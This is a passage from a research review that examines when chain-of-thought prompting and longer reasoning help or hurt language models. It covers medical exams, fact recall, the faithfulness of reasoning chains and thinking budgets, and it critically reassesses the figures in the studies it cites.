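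Rearranging the options had an even larger effect, changing the model's answer on an average of 59% of questions across four kinds of rearrangement. Moving every option along by one place cut accuracy to 20.2%, which is worse than guessing. That figure is hard to accept because the model averaged 45.1% over four orderings of 1,000 questions in another of the paper's experiments, with little difference between orderings. Accuracy could fall below guessing if the answer key didn't match the moved options, though the two match in the paper's one worked example. The effect of option order is probably real but smaller than these figures.

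### Cut-off chains and misread answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan capped every output at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and marked an answer wrong if their program found no valid letter. The cap is ample for a single letter but tight for a chain of thought that discusses four options in turn. They argue that misread answers can't explain the drop in accuracy, since the program failed to find a letter in only 2.1% of step-by-step answers, against 1.4% of direct ones. But the program took the first valid letter it found, and a chain that goes through the options in order usually starts with A, so the program could record A even when the chain reached a different answer.

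One of the paper's examples shows how the token limit could matter. A six-month-old has a white, curd-like patch inside the cheek that leaves a red mark when rubbed. The correct answer is D, candidiasis (thrush). The model starts with option A, tuberculosis, which it describes as rare in children, and has just begun option B when it reaches the token limit. The paper records the answer as A and counts the case as faulty reasoning, although the model never reached option D.

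Chain-of-thought prompting also raised the share of A answers from 45.9% to 52.3%. Either cut-off reasoning chains or a preference for the first option would explain this rise. Rerunning the test with a higher cap on output length would show how much of the 5.7-point accuracy loss remains.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more obvious case. Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% on GSM8K, where it normally gets about 92%, because its built-in reasoning was on and it reached the token limit before giving an answer. A 65-point drop is large enough to make people suspect a fault, but a 5-point drop with the same cause could be mistaken for a real effect. To guard against such faults, *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports both accuracy and the share of outputs that contain exactly one valid option.

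Unreadable answers may also have contributed to the loss of accuracy on patient records. Wu and colleagues limited their analysis of concept overlap to models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time with a chain of thought, which implies that some of the 95 models did not.

### What can go wrong in the reasoning

Grading faults are unlikely to explain every loss in accuracy, and another proposed cause is that errors compound. If each step is right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the answer, then a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, a ten-step chain succeeds 82% of the time and a forty-step chain 45%. Real chains fail less often than this formula predicts, because a model can correct a mistake or choose the right multiple-choice option despite one.

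The larger losses on long chains in patient records fit this account, but they show only a correlation. Zhan and colleagues' length test is better evidence, because they set the length themselves and accuracy still fell beyond a certain point. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy in reasoning models also often rises and then falls as chains get longer. That pattern doesn't prove that errors compound, however. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers another explanation, that models have a limited capacity to attend to what is already in their context.

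A model can also reach the right answer in its chain of thought and then abandon it. When prompted directly about treating acute gout, MedGemma correctly chose colchicine. With a chain of thought, it wrote that colchicine works for acute attacks, discussed side effects, and then chose allopurinol, which the paper describes as contraindicated during an attack. On a question about the longest cranial nerve, it first named the vagus, then switched to another nerve after discussing the combined length of that nerve's branches.

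Sadanandan and Behzadan read 200 of the cases where step-by-step prompting turned a right answer wrong, and found that the reasoning contradicted itself in about a quarter of them. They did not check the cases where it turned a wrong answer right, and reasoning that corrects an early mistake also contradicts itself. The examples therefore show that a model can reason away from a right answer, but not that this is the main cause of the lost accuracy.

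Tests outside medicine suggest the effect depends on the task. In *BrainBench* (2026), a commonsense test, extra reasoning helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is wrong. It lowered accuracy on some physics questions and word-scope puzzles where the first answer was sometimes right. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on a fine-grained emotion test, but lowered scores in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler review-sentiment tasks.

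### Tasks on which deliberation also hurts people

Psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of these tasks for language models. They predicted that chain-of-thought prompting would lower accuracy only on tasks where people do worse for a reason that also applies to models, such as the limits of language.

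In one task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and decides whether a new string follows them too. People often get a feel for such patterns without being able to state them. Chain-of-thought prompting cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%, and seven of the eight models tested with and without it did worse with it. In another task, the model has to find a given person's face among five that fit the same verbal description. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of all six models tested, with GPT-4o falling from 64.0% to 51.2%.

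A third task involves a rule with exceptions. The model learns the labels of ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also has a unique colour that identifies it. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to get all ten right when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it used a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, it stayed at about eight out of ten in many passes, which is the score it would get by following the rule and ignoring the exceptions.

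The remaining tasks did not show the human pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of logical contradictions, but did not reliably change how well models judged water levels in tilted cups. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features, which overloads human memory but fits easily in a prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 43% to 20% on the easiest version of this task, but it often returned no answer after reasoning, so the drop is again partly a grading problem.

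Liu and colleagues compared 50 of their results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues' study, and found that accuracy losses were more common and larger in their own. Human psychology is therefore some guide to where chain-of-thought prompting will lower accuracy. None of the six tasks needs specialist knowledge, though. The vehicle task is perhaps the closest to professional work, since medicine and law are full of exceptions. But it tests whether a model can learn new exceptions from feedback, while an exam tests exceptions the model may already have learned in training.

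### Do the written steps determine the answer?

Another suggested cause is that the reasoning stops reflecting the text it is about. With patient records, accuracy losses were larger when the reasoning shared fewer concepts with the record. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. As part of an audit of 14 models, they changed the text and checked whether the reasoning changed with it. They used 200 questions from each of four medical question sets and 30 kinds of edit, and collected about 364,000 outputs.

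One set of edits changed clinical details in the question, turning "mild" into "severe", for example, or an adult patient into a child. Xu and colleagues then checked whether the new chain contained the changed detail and whether the answer was different. These are the results for 10,615 edited questions on 11 models:

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain contains the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
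| Chain does not contain it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In one case, "acute mountain sickness" was replaced with "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Searching for the changed word could miss a paraphrase, so a language model also judged each reasoning chain by its meaning. By that measure, neither the chain nor the answer changed in 74.3% of cases.

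That share overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and a chain can omit a detail that makes no difference and still be based on the question. The 16.6% is more troubling, because the answer changed after the edit and nothing in the chain indicated why. The clinicians also assessed 75 changed answers for harm, and both considered ten of them clinically harmful.

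Xu and colleagues next damaged the reasoning chains. They cut a chain in half, deleted a step, altered a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two steps, then had the model continue from there to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models it was at most 1.6 points. They also compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering on nine models. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points. The mean loss was larger, at 4.1 points, because three models lost more than 10 points each.

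The results from damaged chains are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models were still given the question. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that such a test is informative only if the model does clearly worse from the question alone. Otherwise it may ignore the damaged chain and work from the question. Most of the models in the audit did about as well without a chain, so they do not meet this condition. Many of the edits were also mild, such as changing a random number by at most seven or inserting a remark about the order of operations, and may have left the medical argument intact.

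Other experiments suggest that the steps are more than decorative. Garcia found that models settled on their final answer early in the chain in fewer than 5% of arithmetic cases. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), a model that read a finished chain still benefited from it after the researchers deleted every sentence stating the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found rare cases of misleading chains on ordinary prompts. It recommends using chains to spot unreliable answers, not to certify good ones.

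The audit's accuracy results also seem to conflict with the idea that the written steps had no influence on the answer. If that were true, asking for the steps could not lower accuracy, yet Llama 3.1 8B lost 12.1 points. Misread answers are a less likely cause here than in the MedGemma study, because Xu and colleagues took the answer from the end of each output and failed to read it in no more than 3% of cases. The steps may therefore influence the answer in at least some of these models, and the audit's edits may have been too mild to show it.

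## Can a model reason its way to a fact it cannot at first recall?

A chain of thought adds no information from outside the model, so it can help with a factual question only if the weights already hold something useful. Published results on this seem to conflict. One group found that longer reasoning hardly changes how many facts a model gets right and often adds wrong answers, while another found that reasoning brings out facts that the same model almost never produces without it.

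### Longer reasoning, same accuracy

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, had 14 reasoning models reason for progressively longer on three closed-book tests: SimpleQA; FACTS Parametric, a set of questions of wide public interest; and FRAMES, where each question combines several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died?). Depending on the model, they raised an effort setting, raised a cap on reasoning tokens, or inserted the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. They instructed most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

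Accuracy mostly stayed flat as models reasoned more. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting and scored almost the same on all three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA as the token cap rose from 256 to 1,024, but at the lowest cap they often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning.

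Wrong answers often became more common with more reasoning. On SimpleQA they rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b and by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95% of the questions it newly got wrong. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but 93% of the errors it avoided on SimpleQA became "I don't know". In both cases the extra reasoning mainly changed whether the model answered. The instruction to decline doesn't explain the flat accuracy, since accuracy on SimpleQA also stayed flat for GPT-5 and o3-mini without it.

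SimpleQA includes a question about when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AI association AAAI. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b listed 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possibilities and then declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested 2008, changed to "maybe in 2005", and then gave evidence for 2005, including a line on a CV and a list on the association's website, neither of which it could access. It ended up "fairly sure" of 2005.

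Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which seems a fair description of that chain. Their broader evidence is weaker. They report that on SimpleQA the wrong answer first appears 17% of the way through the model's chains at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than it did at low effort.

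### What the information argument proves

Zhao and colleagues also argue that for some questions, no amount of extra reasoning can help. One example is a person's birthday when nothing in the question hints at the date. They call this an arbitrary fact. There are m equally likely answers, and knowing other people's birthdays doesn't narrow them down.

The true date can affect the model's answer only through the weights. It may have appeared in the training text, which set the weights. The weights and the prompt then fix the probabilities of everything the model writes, and the final answer depends on what it has written. If A is the true answer, p̂ the trained model, T all the text it generates and R̂ its final answer, the dependence runs one way:

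$$A \rightarrow \hat{p} \rightarrow T \rightarrow \hat{R}$$

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that information can be lost along such a sequence but never gained. For a given prompt c,

$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c) \le I(A;T\mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)$$

The final answer therefore can't carry more information about the truth than the weights do. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a ceiling on accuracy:

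$$\Pr[\hat{R}=A\mid c] \le \frac{I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday, m is 365. If the weights hold no information about the date, the formula gives an upper limit on accuracy of about 12%. This limit is loose, because a blind guess would be right only 0.3% of the time. But it does not depend on the length of the reasoning, so a million extra tokens would not raise it. Nor would a vote over many samples from one model.

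The ceiling also explains how wrong answers can increase. The share of questions a model gets wrong is the share it answers minus the share it gets right, so once accuracy reaches the ceiling, answering more questions can only add errors. Models have been observed to answer more questions when they reason for longer, but the theorem doesn't predict this.

When a model's weights don't hold a fact, the remedy is retrieval, because a search tool can supply evidence that doesn't come from the weights. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions about obscure facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without one, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

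The proof is sound, but it doesn't measure how much information the weights hold about any real question. If a model's accuracy stays flat as it reasons for longer, the accuracy curve doesn't show whether the model never stored the missing facts or stored them in a way that longer reasoning fails to reach.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for stored facts that models can recall by reasoning. They used three models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B), so both conditions used the same weights. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and from EntityQuestions, which fills simple templates with names.

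They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each sample is right with probability p, then for that question

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the reported score is the average over all questions. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A fact that a model produces in only 2% of its answers adds almost nothing to pass@1, but its pass@100 is 87%. The measure therefore helps to separate two effects of reasoning. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers likelier, the gap between on and off would shrink as k grew, because without reasoning the model would find the same answers after enough attempts.

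The gap usually persisted and often widened. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and the ones that need several steps didn't benefit more. So the gain seems to come from better recall rather than from breaking a hard question into parts.

A high pass@100 is of little direct use to someone who doesn't know the answer, because they can't tell which of the hundred answers is right. It can also rise because a model guesses more widely, for instance by naming a different year each time. Calderon and colleagues checked for this on their own questions and found that models trained to reason were more consistently right with reasoning on, whereas wider guessing would have made them less consistent.

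### Why reasoning helps when there is nothing to work out

Gekhman and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the reasoning improves accuracy. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. Accuracy rose from 0.206 with reasoning off to 0.262 with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

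Part of that gain might come from the reasoning mode itself, if the model had more training with reasoning switched on. A single copy of the sentence, with reasoning on, controls for this, and it helped less than the full-length filler. The extra tokens therefore seem to help even though they carry no content, presumably because the model does some computation for each one. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined. Wei and colleagues found no such gain from a row of dots on arithmetic problems, but their models had not been trained to use a long chain of thought.

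Filler never matched real reasoning on pass@k, so the content of the reasoning matters too. The chains rarely contained a derivation. They listed candidates, described searches that the model couldn't carry out, and mentioned related facts. To test whether the related facts help, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from each chain, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list, with reasoning switched off. The list recovered most of the pass@k gain and did considerably better than filler of the same length.

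In one example, the researchers asked the model for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla, which is wrong. With reasoning, it went through the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered Birendra with reasoning off when given only the list of earlier kings, whereas filler of similar length led it to name the seventh king. The researchers call this effect factual priming, by analogy with human memory, where thinking of one idea makes related ones easier to recall.

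The experiment may have leaked some answers to the model, because the filter removed statements that linked the answer to the question but left in other mentions of the answer. In some cases, the model may only have had to pick the right name from the list.

Priming can also lead to wrong answers, because some of the facts the model lists are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in up to 100 chains per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains whose facts were all correct ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

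Much of that difference could arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared chains on the same question and fitted a line predicting the success rate of chains with a false fact from that of clean chains. A slope of 1 would mean that false facts make no difference, and the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. These slopes may still overstate the effect, because some success rates rest on as few as ten chains and random error in the clean-chain rates flattens the line. False facts plausibly lower the success rate, but the size of the effect for a given question is uncertain.

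In a simulation, keeping only the reasoning chains that contained facts, all of them correct, raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This isn't practical as it stands, because a system that can look up every intermediate fact to check it could usually look up the answer.

### How the results fit together

The information bound limits what a model can get out of its weights, and most models fall short of that limit when they answer immediately. Calderon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they measured storage and recall separately. The leading models they tested had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts, but without reasoning they couldn't recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, that share fell to 11% or 12%.

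In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. Some of the recovered facts that had failed the test may have been stored after all, since the test can miss a fact, and others may have been educated guesses. Stored facts were also probably more likely to have narrowly missed the pass mark for recall, so a small improvement would lift more of them above it. That could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

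A separate experiment with Llama 3.1 provides similar evidence. When the model failed to answer a question, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave it the first token of the right answer. This hint corrected about 60% of the failures that reasoning also corrected in at least one of 16 attempts, but only 27% to 34% of the others. Some of these corrections will be lucky guesses, because a first token also narrows down the candidates. Still, the hint and reasoning are quite different aids, and they worked largely on the same questions, as one would expect if the model had stored those answers.

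The two groups also varied different things, which helps reconcile their findings. Gekhman and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, while the flat curves show the effect of adding more reasoning when the model already does some. Zhao and colleagues also compared reasoning at a low setting with none, and their SimpleQA results are below. The last column, calculated from their figures, excludes questions the model declined.

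| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Right when it answered, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

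GPT-5 doubled its score with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. When it used about ten times as many, a combined score that also penalises wrong answers stayed at around 52%. A few hundred tokens therefore seem to be enough for most of the improvement that reasoning can provide.

The last column gives a reason for caution about accuracy gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash got nearly twice as many questions right with reasoning on, but it also answered far more of them, and its success rate when it did answer hardly changed. Some of its gain may therefore reflect a greater willingness to answer. This matters for Gekhman and colleagues' filler and priming experiments, which used this model. However, it scored 20.6% without reasoning in their tests, which suggests that it declined less often there, though the questions weren't identical.

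Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar pattern on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and on Natural Questions. Suppressing the reasoning of three models lowered their scores by 6.9 points on average, while prompting reasoning models to think step by step added 0.8. They then trained gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions, rewarding it only for right answers. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, although its chains of thought grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average. Its SimpleQA score rose by 0.6 points from 3.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The training may have taught the model to recall better or simply to guess better, and Ma and Hewitt couldn't see a clear improvement in the reasoning itself.

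The information bound is therefore probably not the main reason that accuracy levels off in the strongest models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall one fact in nine even after reasoning, although they had stored nearly all of the facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the right answer sometimes appeared among 100 samples when a typical single answer was wrong. The strongest models seem to level off below the bound because longer reasoning is a poor way to find the stored facts they still haven't recalled. For small models on obscure questions, the bound itself is a likelier explanation.

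### From encyclopaedia facts to medicine

Expert facts are often obscure, and obscurity affects recall more than storage in leading models. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones directly but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. If medical facts are like rare Wikipedia facts, reasoning should help a leading model recall them. However, models may have stored hospital protocols and specialist journals less well than Wikipedia.

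The evidence from medicine is less encouraging, but it comes from smaller models. In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions with worked reasoning. Accuracy rose as the models were allowed more reasoning, up to about 4,000 tokens, and then levelled off. Forcing the models to continue, by replacing the end of their reasoning with "Wait", brought little or no improvement.

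Two of their failures show how a false belief can survive longer reasoning. One question required the model to know that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples lacked this fact and got the answer wrong. A version of the same size trained on 23,000 examples and the 32-billion-parameter model both got it right after shorter reasoning. The other question was about a girl whose kidneys had fused at their lower ends, and the model had to name the artery that stops such kidneys from rising to their normal position. It first gave the right answer, the inferior mesenteric artery, but when the researchers forced it to reconsider, it made a false claim about the anatomy and changed its answer.

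Huang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the main obstacle. Their results are consistent with that: after training on 1,000 examples, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.2% across their medical tests and the 7-billion-parameter model 57.8%. But larger models reason better as well as knowing more, and the study didn't test whether the models had stored the facts they failed to recall. The smaller model may have stored the fact about the artery without being able to recall it, and the additional training may have taught it to do so.

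Checking medical text for errors gives a similar result. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them containing one factual error, and tested whether models could find the errors. It scored the models by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Forcing the 32-billion-parameter m1 model to reason for longer lowered its F1 for locating errors from 0.508 to 0.493. The F1 of s1.1-32B, a general reasoning model, rose from 0.311 to 0.332. Both changes are small, and the second contradicts the paper's claim that forced reasoning brought no gain.

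He et al. attribute the harm to "over-criticism", in which a model that keeps looking for errors starts to flag correct text as wrong. This resembles gpt-oss-20b answering questions it had sensibly declined. Experts attributed 76% of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on this task to insufficient medical knowledge, but that category is broad and includes outdated information, confusion between related conditions, and even verdicts that contradict the model's own reasoning.

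*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) tries to measure the two separately. GPT-4o splits a model's chain into t steps, looks up the medical claim in each step in textbooks, and judges whether the two agree. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that pass. For the quality of the reasoning, a second language model reads the chain one step at a time, and after each step the researchers measure its perplexity on the correct answer, which is high when that answer would surprise it. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

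$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\text{PPL}_{i-1}-\text{PPL}_i\right)$$

A false step can score well on this measure if it points towards the right answer, while a true but irrelevant step scores nothing. The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, so the score is the total fall in perplexity divided by the number of steps. A chain with more steps therefore scores lower than a shorter one that reaches the same final perplexity, so the score reflects brevity as well as good reasoning.

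In four of the five medical tests, accuracy correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with Information Gain. The gap was widest on PubMedQA, where the correlations were 0.897 for the Knowledge Index and 0.465 for Information Gain. These figures come from only a handful of variants of one 7-billion-parameter model, and a high correlation can easily arise by chance with so few data points. It is also odd that knowledge should matter most on PubMedQA, because its questions normally come with the abstract that answers them.

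A more informative comparison is between two of those models, the ordinary Qwen 2.5 and a version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, mostly on mathematics and code. After the same medical training, the ordinary model averaged 52.8% on the medical tests and the one trained to reason averaged 38.1%. Their Information Gain was nearly the same (2.35 and 2.25), but 63% of the ordinary model's steps were factually correct, against 56% of the other's, so skill at mathematical reasoning didn't make up for weaker medical knowledge.

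Another result from the same study fits the recall findings better. Rewarding the ordinary model for correct answers, without training it on worked reasoning, raised its Knowledge Index from 49.7 to 60.2. The researchers think this training steered the model away from reasoning chains with false facts and taught it few new facts. If so, even a 7-billion-parameter model had more correct medical knowledge in its weights than appeared in its reasoning before this training.

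None of these medical studies tests storage and recall separately, so they can't show that models handle medical facts differently from Wikipedia facts. Model size could explain much of the contrast, since small models lack many encyclopaedia facts too, and turning reasoning on didn't help Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B answer more SimpleQA questions correctly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that their automated method could build the same test from other collections of text, which might include drug labels or court rulings.

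Specialist training can make facts harder to recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model for a specialised domain cut its TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its multiple-choice scores on MedMCQA and MMLU held steady or rose slightly. These tests cover different facts, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model still held the trivia it could no longer produce. But the multiple-choice scores alone would not have revealed the loss.

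## Do step-by-step prompts still matter for models trained to reason?

Step-by-step prompts mostly don't matter for the strongest models, because these models already write a chain of thought before they answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes how developers moved reasoning out of the prompt and into the model in stages. Users now control how much the model reasons by setting an effort level (such as low, medium or high) or a thinking budget, which caps reasoning tokens. Providers charge for those tokens, as *Exstill* (2026) notes, so more reasoning usually costs more, and it usually takes longer too.

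The settings have similar names but work in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword. Qwen3 reasons as usual until the system interrupts it when the budget runs out. The developers of Kimi K3 penalised it during training for exceeding a token budget. A model trained on short budgets can learn to plan a short argument, while an interrupted model has to answer from an unfinished one.

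OpenAI told users of its early reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step", according to The Decoder. For its 2026 model GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises against prescribing steps unless the exact path matters. This advice fits the insider-trading results, where most reasoning models reasoned worse when they had to follow the experts' steps.

### The Wharton tests

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report from the Wharton business school, tested step-by-step prompting on eight models. They asked all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 25 times under each of three prompts. One told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking, another told it to think step by step, and the third gave only the question and left the form of the answer open.

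The table shows how the step-by-step prompt changed scores compared with the direct one, in percentage points.

| Model | Trained to reason | Average accuracy | Questions right all 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 | Fell |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | No | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No clear change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
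| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 (may be chance) | Fell |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 | No clear change |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 | No clear change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 | −13.1 |

The step-by-step prompt added 5 to 15 seconds (35% to 600%) to the response times of non-reasoning models. It added 10 to 20 seconds (20% to 80%) for reasoning models and raised their scores by about 3 points at best.

The Wharton results suggest that chain-of-thought prompting helps non-reasoning models on very hard science questions, a point Sprague and colleagues' tests had not settled. But part of the gain arises because the direct prompt used for comparison forbids reasoning. When Meincke and colleagues left the form of the answer open, many models wrote out some steps anyway, and asking those models for steps made little difference. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*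 (2026) lists the baselines in earlier studies, several of which also told the model to give only the answer. Someone who normally just types in a question can expect a smaller gain from asking for steps than such studies report.

### Why a better average can come with fewer perfect records

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, it gets all 25 attempts right with probability p²⁵. That is 78% when p is 0.99 and 36% when p is 0.96.

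Suppose a model answers ten questions 25 times each without step-by-step reasoning, and always gets the same five right and the other five wrong. Its average accuracy is 50%, and it answers half the questions correctly every time. With a chain of thought, it gets the first five right 96% of the time and the other five 30% of the time. Its average accuracy rises to 63%, but the expected share of questions it answers correctly all 25 times falls to 18%. In this example, chain of thought corrects some wrong answers but makes the right ones slightly less reliable, perhaps because the model can reason differently on each attempt.

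For someone who asks a question once, the average is the better guide. The stricter measure matters to a firm whose software asks a model the same question repeatedly and needs the right answer every time. It counts a question with 24 right answers out of 25 as a failure. Gemini 1.5 Pro's drop of 17.2 points is a net loss of 34 questions, and it may have answered some of them wrong only once. o4-mini gained 5.6 points on a looser measure, the share of questions answered correctly in most attempts, which is roughly the share that a vote among its answers would get right.

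More reasoning doesn't have to make a model less consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests reliability rather than expert knowledge, raising Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average score from 82.2% to 87.1%. The share of questions it got right on all four attempts rose more, from 73.4% to 81.7%.

### Thinking budgets in medicine

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, measured how accuracy changes with the number of reasoning tokens. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 70 billion on 15 medical sets of 200 multiple-choice questions each. They compared no reasoning, limits of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, and unlimited reasoning.

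Small models gained 15 to 20 points from reasoning and large ones 5 to 10. Most of the improvement came in the first 256 tokens, and little came after 512. Bi and colleagues summarise the pattern with a logarithmic formula, where T is the budget in tokens, M the model's size in billions of parameters, and γ a constant for the difficulty of the question set:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.08\,\ln(T+1) + 0.12\,\ln(M) + \gamma$$

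A logarithm has the right general shape, since each doubling of a large budget adds about the same amount. But the coefficients can't be right, because they imply that 256 tokens of reasoning add 44 points, at least twice the gains reported. They also imply a 59-point gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, whereas the paper reports scores of 45% and 62.5% on the harder heart-disease questions.

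Accuracy also varied by specialty. With no limit on reasoning, the largest Qwen3 scored 88.5% on the easier heart-disease questions and 59.5% on the harder neurology ones. Neurology and gastroenterology questions seemed to need longer reasoning than those on heart or lung disease. Each set had 200 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points, and small differences between specialties may be due to chance.

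The DeepSeek models have no budget setting, so Bi and colleagues had each model write its full chain, cut the chain after the chosen number of tokens, and took an answer from what remained. They take the similar curves for the two families as evidence that the result is general. But Qwen3's setting also works by interruption, so both curves show how models perform when their reasoning is cut short. A model trained to reason briefly might do better with the same number of tokens.

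One of the paper's cases shows that cutting reasoning short can make a model's answers inconsistent. A woman has had worsening nerve damage for eight months, but doctors found high blood sugar only two months ago. This timing makes diabetes an unlikely cause, and the correct answer is an abnormal blood protein. The largest Qwen3 model chose that answer with no reasoning and with limits of 64 and 128 tokens. It gave four different answers at 256 tokens and three at 512, although the paper recommends these budgets for standard diagnosis. At 1,024 tokens it returned to the correct answer. The medical m1 models kept improving up to about 4,000 tokens, so 512 is not a safe general limit.

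### Worked examples no longer add much

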